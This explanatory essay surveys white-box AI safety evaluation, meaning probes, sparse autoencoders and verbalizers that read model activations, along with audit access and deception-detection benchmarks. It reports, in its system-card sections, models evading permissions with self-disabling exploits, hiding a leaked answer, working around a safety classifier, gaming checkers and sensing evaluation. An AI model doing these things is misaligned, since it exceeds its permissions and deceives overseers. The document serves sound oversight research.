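# White-box safety evaluations that do not require understanding the whole network

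## What a white-box evaluation is, and why behaviour alone may not be enough

A white-box safety evaluation tests an AI model using the numbers inside the model as well as the text it produces. Most safety tests are black-box evaluations, in which an evaluator writes prompts, reads the replies and judges whether they are dangerous, dishonest or biased. A white-box evaluator also records what the network computes while producing its reply, and searches those records for concerning cognition. This means internal processing that would worry an evaluator, such as planning to deceive a user, which may not show in the output.

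This approach to evaluation comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design the training process, but training produces internal procedures that nobody wrote and that developers mostly cannot describe. Nobody has a complete description of a large network, so it matters whether an evaluator can work without one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with about thirty authors, lists this as question 1a on safety evaluations: are robust "white box" evaluations possible "that detect concerning internal patterns without needing to understand the entire network"? Question 1c concerns what such evaluations would miss: "How can we validate that learned features capture all concerning patterns of reasoning?" The questions are linked because an evaluator who examines only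 part of a network still has to account for the rest.

### What there is to read, and who may read it

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers that each change them, then converts the final result into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector the network computes for a given token at a given layer. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record every activation, but interpreting them is harder because the numbers come without labels.

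Sharkey and colleagues explain that labelling each entry of an activation, or "neuron", separately fails because single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that tend to be active when a particular concept is present. If *a* is an activation and *v* is a unit vector along the feature's direction, the dot product *v* · *a* = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … measures how strongly the feature is active. A feature for "this statement is false" would give a high value when the model processes a falsehood and a low value otherwise. Two common ways to find such directions are probes (small classifiers trained on labelled activations) and sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large dictionary of features without labels). Sharkey and colleagues also list the extent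 to which networks store concepts as directions as an open problem.

Outsiders have access to none of this unless the developer allows it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) extended a vocabulary borrowed from software security.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs, sees outputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand or by trial and error |
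| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as sampling probabilities or some activations | Guide attacks by the probabilities, study whatever internals the developer releases |
| De facto white-box | Runs any procedure on the model, without being able to copy its parameters | Compute gradients, fine-tune, apply interpretability tools |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning, without restriction | All of the above, and copy the model |
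| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Trace a problem to data or method, choose better tests |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access, because an auditor can have it with or without seeing the model's activations. Developers' main objection to white-box access is that weights might leak. De facto white-box access addresses this by letting the auditor send code to the developer's servers and receive only the results. The kind of partial reading described in question 1a may need even less access, because a trained probe runs on recorded activations and doesn't require the weights.

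### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues start with the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Testers can't safely ignore the prompts that look like gibberish, because attackers who can compute gradients produce strings that look meaningless to people but break a model's safeguards. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, were strings that researchers had optimised on open models and then reused.

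Evaluators must therefore choose which inputs to test, and the results depend on their guesses about which ones are relevant. A test set will miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on some bad behaviour) if its author never thought of the trigger. A hiring model may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Developers who know the tests can make matters worse by correcting the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

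Asking the model to explain its decisions does not solve this problem. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations tend not to be faithful to the reasoning behind their decisions.

Their last premise is that, as a matter of logic, an output can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of outputs can show that none does without further assumptions. Random sampling provides an assumption that supports a limited conclusion. If an evaluator draws 3,000 prompts at random from a population and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about one in a thousand prompts from that population. This bound doesn't cover prompts from other populations, such as those that come from attackers or unforeseen situations, and it is too weak where a single failure would be catastrophic.

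The premises about coverage and guesswork seem hard to dispute. The logical premise is also true, but it supports white-box evaluation less than it first appears to, because an evaluator who records activations on 3,000 prompts has still seen only 3,000 prompts. According to Casper and colleagues, a thorough understanding of the computation could overcome this limit by letting an auditor predict behaviour over broad classes of input, but scaling such analysis is an open challenge. A partial reading has a different, smaller benefit. The evaluator no longer has to find the exact input on which the model misbehaves, only one on which the concerning cognition occurs behind a harmless reply. The size of this benefit depends on how often the internal sign appears without the bad output, which has to be determined by experiment.

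In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor needs access to the finished model to be sure how it behaves. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to the finished model.

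Cen and Alur also list practical advantages of black-box access. It exposes no trade secrets, and it lets an auditor test a system before release in situations that have not yet arisen. The same audit works on any system with the same kind of input and output, even if the architecture changes. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect each component as well. Their view differs less from that of Casper and colleagues than the papers' titles might suggest, since they say that black-box access does not suffice in every context and that auditors may need, for example, the model's output probabilities. But they doubt that auditors often need the entire learning pipeline, because audits tailored to every system would not scale.

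Cen and Alur argue that a firm's human recruiters can spoil an audit by misreporting whom they would hire, whereas the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. This guarantee holds unless the system recognises a test and responds differently to it. Volkswagen's diesel engines, for example, ran software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until it ended.

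### Models that behave well because they are under test

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made this possibility central to his argument a year earlier, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He worries about deceptive alignment, in which a model has aims its developers did not intend and behaves well under observation to protect those aims. Checking such a model means competing with a capable adversary, and Hubinger suspects that this may be harder than finding a training process that never produces a deceptive model.

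Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) explains why this worry applies more to some evaluations than to others. It distinguishes capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. Suppose a model can answer questions about biological weapons but deliberately gives wrong answers. The evaluator can fine-tune it on half of a set of questions with known answers and test it on the other half. During fine-tuning, every deliberate mistake raises the loss, and gradient descent changes the weights to remove the mistakes. To keep its ability hidden, the model would have to arrange its own processing so that training fails to change it. This is called gradient hacking, and Hubinger expects it to remain very difficult until models are well beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning gives weaker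 protection because it can only reward successes that occur, so if a model never attempts the task, there is nothing to reinforce.

Alignment has no counterpart to this procedure. A deceptive model that acts aligned already scores well, so training has nothing to correct, and nobody has ground truth for what a model would do if it believed it was unobserved. Disguising the test may not help for long, because a cautious model could assume that every situation is a test until it saw evidence that no evaluator could fake. One example, which Hubinger takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but an evaluator who cannot find them cannot put them into a fake scenario.

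So a behavioural alignment test is trustworthy only if there is a separate reason to believe that the model is not gaming it. Hubinger thought deceptive alignment quite likely. A reader who thinks it unlikely can still accept this point, but will find ordinary behavioural tests more reassuring than Hubinger does. He wanted to keep those tests and combine them with a standard for understanding the model that becomes stricter as its measured capabilities rise.

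He proposes examining the developer rather than the model. The developer would have to show that they understand what sort of model they got and why they got it. He thinks the standard should allow any method, including mechanistic interpretability, and should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. In a follow-up comment he adds that the guarantee should cover the worst case, because a guarantee of good average performance over a narrow set of inputs would have the same weakness as behavioural testing.

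Hubinger then goes through the candidates available at the time and finds each of them wanting:

- **Causal scrubbing** tests an explanation of a network by replacing the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour survives. It can confirm that an explanation includes enough. It cannot confirm that everything included is needed, so the empty claim that the whole model matters for everything would pass. It also prescribes one form of understanding, and its verdict depends on a chosen set of inputs. A commenter replied that Redwood Research, the laboratory working on the method, was trying out penalties for larger explanations.
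- **Auditing games** ask investigators to find differences or flaws in a range of models. They measure how good the investigators' tools are, which is a different matter from how well a developer understands one particular model.
- **Prediction tests** ask the developer to forecast how the model will behave in new situations. A developer could succeed by training a similar model and watching it, with no gain in understanding. Success on testable forecasts also need not carry over to the one that counts, whether the model will turn on its developers, which nobody can stage in advance.

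He suggested partial substitutes in the comments, such as requiring developers to explain every past failure, but he did not claim to have a solution. *When can we trust model evaluations?* lists the key assumption behind each kind of behavioural test, but its entry for understanding-based evaluation is "???".

### Access, classification and understanding

Discussions of white-box evaluation often conflate access to a model's internals, classification based on them, and understanding of them. Access permits an auditor to examine the internals, but the auditor may have every weight without knowing what any of them does. A classifier trained on internals may reliably flag statements as probable lies even though nobody knows why the activations for lies differ from the rest. Understanding, as Sharkey and colleagues define it, is knowledge of the mechanisms that lets a person predict the network's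 behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

Sharkey and colleagues nonetheless use "white-box" and "understanding-based" as two names for the search for internal signs of concern, and cite Hubinger for the second. His standard is different. A developer could in principle meet it without reading any activations, if some other account of the training convincingly explained the resulting model. A working probe would not meet it. From the probe's flag, an evaluator can learn that something resembles past examples of deception, but not what the model is or why training produced it, and the flag carries no worst-case guarantee. A "yes" to question 1a would therefore not satisfy Hubinger's demand, though such a probe could still be very useful to people who don't understand the model.

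### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

According to Casper and colleagues, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had black-box access and a little documentation in early 2024. Access had widened only somewhat by June 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the model and a "railfree" version of it, the raw chain of thought (the working text that a model writes before its answer), and updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. A raw chain of thought is still text that the model writes, so the doubt about whether a model's explanations are faithful applies to it too.

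In September, after OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made larger promises, both saying they would bring independent evaluators inside. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. According to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them in public. Other evaluators get less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, on the lowest of three tiers, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission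 to publish. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Casper and colleagues had suggested on-site auditing two years before, citing nuclear inspectors as the precedent.

Much of what an employee can see is outside-the-box information, such as documents, incident records and colleagues' opinions. METR does not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The lack of access to architecture could matter for white-box work, because an evaluator who wants to read activations needs either some knowledge of the layers that produce them or a tool from the developer that hides those details.

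OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, an evaluation group that specialises in deceptive behaviour, has six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals during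 training.

Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are narrow, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons. Mowshowitz,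 who welcomed the choice of assessors, pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

The Goodfire agreement matters most for white-box evaluation because it is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse model internals. Mother Jones also considers its terms the vaguest. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work proceeds, but OpenAI names its own researchers as the primary audience, and they will use the findings to improve the models. That may well make the models safer, but as Mowshowitz remarks, the arrangement is closer to contract work than to an audit.

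## How a partial reading of a network can raise a flag

An evaluator who examines only part of a network usually starts with the activation vector at one layer and one token. A probe turns that vector into a score, a sparse autoencoder turns it into a short list of active features, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a passage of English.

### Turning an activation into a score, a list or a description

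A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a vector with one weight for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. To find *w* and *b*, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, such as lies and true statements, records the activations, and fits the probe by logistic regression so that lies tend to score high. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation on the lies minus the average on the true statements. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes need carefully chosen data and that they detect correlations rather than causes. If most of the lies in the training set concern geography, the probe may simply respond to geography.

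The evaluator also has to decide how high a score must be to count as a flag, which requires only harmless text. For example, the evaluator can run the probe on 10,000 harmless transcripts, rank the scores, and put the threshold just below the 100th highest. About 1% of similar harmless transcripts will then exceed it. Length is one similarity that matters, because the probe scores every token and evaluators often keep only the highest score, so long transcripts have more chances to exceed the threshold. The evaluator cannot tell from harmless text how many concerning transcripts will exceed it.

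A probe finds only the concept that its labels describe, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features at once. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths *f*, and its decoder uses the list to rebuild the activation:

*f* = ReLU(*E* *h* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *D* *f* + *d*

*E* and *D* are learned matrices, *c* and *d* are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

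loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for every active feature and so pushes training toward descriptions with few features. Researchers usually fix the columns of *D* at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. A larger λ gives shorter lists of features and worse reconstructions.

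The features come without labels, so a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label for it, such as "security bypass". Researchers can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that predicts well may still fail when the data change. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a language model to write a label from the feature's direction alone. An evaluator can then set a threshold on the labeled feature's strength, as with a probe.

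The natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built it from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers replace the usual vector of a placeholder token in the prompt with the activation *h*, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It processes the paragraphs, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into *ĥ*, an estimate of *h*. Training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction.

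This objective rewards neither truth nor readability, so the two copies could settle on a private code. The researchers therefore first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and trained both copies on its summaries. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this stage and 60–80% by the end of training. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code.

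It is weaker evidence that the explanations are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contain false claims about the text the model has just processed, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred over several tokens. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that explanations can also leave out information that the activation holds. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that the explanations picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, and linear probes classified the same activations better. The method also takes a lot of computation.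 It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so evaluators can apply it to selected passages but not to a whole training run.

### Why a correlation may be enough

All these readings are correlational. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this may be enough for an evaluation, and that white-box evaluations are therefore "likely feasible today". They concede that features that respond when a model recognises deception, in a novel or a user's email, may be hard to distinguish from the mechanisms that make the model itself deceive. But a detector that fires in both situations still fires when the model deceives, and the evaluator can inspect and discard the false alarms from novels and emails. The evaluator also doesn't need to describe every component, since it might be enough to describe those that are active in the concerning situations.

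The argument depends on the deceiving mechanism raising the signal. Suppose researchers find a feature using stories in which characters lie. The feature may track lying as a subject. It may then stay inactive when the model tells a user that a failed test has passed, because the model is writing an ordinary sentence about software. This detector would do very well on stories but catch none of the model's own lies. There is some reason for optimism, because a model that uses the truth to mislead must carry information about the truth somewhere in its activations. But that information may not lie along the direction found using the stories, so researchers need cases in which the model itself deceives.

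The concerning cases must also occur in the sample. If a model schemes in one transcript out of 10,000 and an evaluator reads its activations on 3,000 random transcripts, there is only about a 26% chance that any of them contains scheming. Sampling more transcripts would raise that chance, as would using prompts that make scheming more likely.

The flagged set must be small enough to review. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 100,000 transcripts are concerning, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

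| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or 8.3%. But the base rate is 0.1%, so a flagged transcript is about 83 times as likely to be concerning as one picked at random. At ten minutes each, reviewers could read the flagged transcripts in about 180 hours, against almost 17,000 hours for the full set. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false flags, so nearly half of all flags would be right. The ten missed cases are harder to find because they are among almost 99,000 unflagged transcripts. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding any.

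Reviewers must also be able to tell the 90 from the 999. This is easy when the transcript turns out to be a crime story, but hard when the output appears harmless and the internal signal is the main evidence, and those are the cases that justify looking inside the model. The reviewer then has to decide whether the model was deceiving or only representing deception, which is the distinction set aside at the start of the argument. The difficulty therefore remains, but it falls to people who have fewer cases to consider and more ways to investigate each one, such as changing the prompt, applying another tool, or altering the activations and rerunning the model.

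### Flags from the training of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied this approach to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. An automated pipeline generated contrasting pairs of texts to identify features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task). Anthropic then sampled transcripts during training and flagged those on which the features' maximum activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

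The false positive rate at this cut-off may not be 1%, because Anthropic does not describe the calibration set as harmless. If the cut-off applies to each feature separately, adding features also increases the number of flags. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

A Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those with an uninteresting cause, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Staff reviewed the most concerning clusters by hand. Another Claude model therefore did much of the work of judging whether the model was acting on a concept or only recognizing it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, objects that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. That worry seems reasonable here too,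 because no person sees the cases that the filter wrongly discards.

The pipeline found real problems. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. The solution was valid and would have passed a test of the output alone, but a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model considered the plan. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones. Anthropic's account of the pipeline gives neither the number of flags nor an estimate of the cases it missed, so readers cannot calculate its recall or false positive rate.

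Anthropic examined two cover-ups from internal coding sessions with earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files and wrote an exploit that would disable itself after running. In a code comment, it justified this as a way to keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time, and the verbalizer described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other, an overly broad search exposed an answer the model had been told not to read. No concerning features were active during the search, which suggests an accident, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious. It wrote openly about widening the interval, so a careful reader of the transcript could have caught it. The internal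 readings were more useful for judging whether the search was innocent and why the exploit was written to disable itself. Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version.

The tools sometimes gave conflicting evidence. When a safety classifier blocked a dangerous permissions flag, the model planned to have the user add the flag later. Secrecy and policy-violation features were active, but the verbalizer's text described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of bypassing a check but did not show that the model represented the act as wrong.

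### What happened when Anthropic changed the features

Researchers can use steering to test whether a feature affects behaviour or only accompanies it. They add the feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs, and watch how the output changes.

In one coding session, the model lacked the credentials it needed and searched the memory of a running process for them while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model refuse the task as unsafe, whereas more searching would be expected if the feature simply drove the behaviour. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model never considered the risky method and used ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification caused refusals.

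Anthropic's explanation is that these features encode both the content of a transgressive action, which can make the idea more available to the model, and a negative connotation, which can trigger refusal. One feature may therefore contribute to both deception and refusal, which makes it harder to distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. A strong signal is still a reason to flag a transcript for review, but the reviewer cannot infer from its strength that the model is about to misbehave.

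Steering the model along emotion-related directions such as "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, like deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. An evaluator who watched only for hostile-sounding features would have missed the directions that made destructive actions more common.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

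Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in automated audits of Mythos Preview, excluding transcripts whose set-up mentioned testing or monitoring. The verbalizer described the activation just before each of the model's replies. Of these turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, in most cases without any mention in the model's text. As a control, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from 465 real coding transcripts and found unspoken awareness in seven. A probe built by subtracting average activations was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the 7.6% figure depends heavily on one method.

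During training, the verbalizer also produced text about graders when the model had written nothing about them. In one task, the model was told to avoid macros but used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer's text described this as a trick to mislead a checker. In a similar case, where the model deleted a test file, the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for grader awareness, perhaps because its dictionary lacked one. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about graders influenced what the model did.

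It tested how evaluation awareness influenced the audits by suppressing three related directions in an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The rate of misaligned behaviour still stayed below that of the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* had included a version of this test in 2025.

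The fullest measurements come from Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the natural language autoencoder on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 explanations indicated a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those it never mentioned this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test for destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude's website.

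Because nobody can check these numbers against the model's actual beliefs, the researchers tested whether the measured rate responded to conditions that should affect it. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the rate and steering away lowered it, while rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it the same. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but they don't show that the model believed it was being tested on 26% of the problems. The measure falsely counted two of 50 real coding transcripts as aware, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. It also missed some cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned testing, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens fell outside those passages.

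Timing can help to separate recognising deception from causing it, as in another Opus 4.6 case. A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Explanations that referred to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, not before it. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. A different method, which traces how features affect the output, supported this interpretation by showing that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

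### Later system cards

Evidence on evaluation awareness is less settled in the later system cards. According to allthings.how, suppressing the related representations increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview card, than in earlier models. Anthropic said that the finding needed further work and released the model before fully resolving it. The small effect on deception in Mythos Preview therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other models. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned being under evaluation more often than either Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, although one automated audit suggested the opposite.

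The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports the earlier finding about transgressive actions. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly when pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware of the transgression at the time. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. That overall judgement rests on behavioural tests as well as on any reading of the model's internals.

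## How the methods do when the right answer is known

Nobody knew for certain whether Claude Mythos Preview was deceiving anyone when its features raised flags, so we can't use those flags to measure the method's accuracy. Measuring recall requires transcripts in which a model definitely deceived someone, and measuring the false positive rate requires transcripts in which it definitely did not. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks these examples.

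### When a false statement is a lie

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. A misleading output isn't enough, so an opossum that plays dead by instinct doesn't qualify. A poker player's bluff does, because the player chooses it for what the opponent will conclude and would play differently against an opponent who thought differently. A language model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. It has learned a response to a name and may have no aim of making Alice believe anything. If a researcher labels its answers "deceptive", a detector of strategic deception may be scored as wrong for correctly not flagging them.

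Role-play creates a similar problem. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. MASK would count the reply as dishonest.

The hardest problem is determining what the model believes. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and a prompt can change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so simple obedience seems a poor explanation. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Researchers usually establish a belief by asking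 the same question in a neutral setting, but this assumes that the model believes the same thing in both settings. Asking again in the original setting is no better, because a model that is keeping up a lie will repeat it.

Labels can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. One method tells the model that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help the user build a bioweapon, and counts a wrong answer as a lie. On an early version of this test, Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, so its answer was unlikely to deceive anyone. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) checked the underlying questions and estimated that about a third may have faulty answer keys. In the resulting dataset, their AI reviewer disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers.

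### The first deception probes

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained a linear probe to separate a model's activations under honest and deceptive prompts, and reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying the released code where it appeared to differ from the described method. The described method averages the probe's scores over each harmless transcript and sets the threshold so that 1% of transcripts exceed it. The code instead pooled the scores of all tokens from all transcripts and used the 99th percentile as the threshold. With the threshold set as described, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe was the same in both cases, and a reader could not tell from the headline figure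 alone how heavily it depended on the threshold.

The ground truth for the early tests was also uncertain. In one scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, the model plays a trading bot that may trade on an inside tip and then has to answer its boss's question about the trade. Smith and colleagues doubt that a lie told in this role is the kind of deception that matters. Another version of the probe uses no scenario. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), it compares the activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?", and its direction is the opposite of the intuitive one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose that direction because it worked better, so a successful probe may explain little.

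### Detecting knowing falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation FAR.AI avoid some of these problems by leaving intent out. Their probes look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, which excludes deception by misleading but true statements. The researchers still have to decide what the model believes, and they offer three criteria for this. A model counts as believing a statement if the transcript contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result, if the model reliably asserts it once the researchers remove the pressure to deny it, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it.

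Meeting any one criterion is enough. The first is the safest, because anyone can check the transcript. The second is valid only if removing the pressure does not also change the belief, and Gemini's behaviour as Qwen casts doubt on that. The third requires evidence that the model did not just learn a reflex that works equally well in training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained their probes mainly on falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with equal numbers of truthful and false examples. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. For example, a truthful or deceptive answer from MASK is followed by the question "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies "Yes" or "No". The label depends on the last reply, so "No" after a deceptive answer counts as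 honest. A probe that only recognised the original deception would fail on half of these examples. Another 18% of the transcripts contain replies that models generated, for instance in deception games or under instructions to lie, and the rest cover special cases such as misreported tool results. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, treating the judgements of another model, Claude Fable 5, as correct.

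They trained four kinds of probe, each on activations from only six layers of the network.

| Probe | What it computes | Parameters, for a 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | A linear score at each layer for one token, averaged over layers | 31,000 |
| MLPEnsemble | The same, with a small two-layer neural network in place of each linear score | 7.9 million |
| EFC | A score from the average of the combined activations and how they vary together across tokens | 4.0 million |
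| Axial | A score from a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers | 7.6 million |

The last two use every token in the final exchange between user and model. In many tests, the researchers also add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the answer themselves. They score the transcript once with "Yes" and once with "No", then subtract one score from the other. If the subject of the conversation raises both scores equally, the subtraction removes its effect.

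### The same denial, true and false

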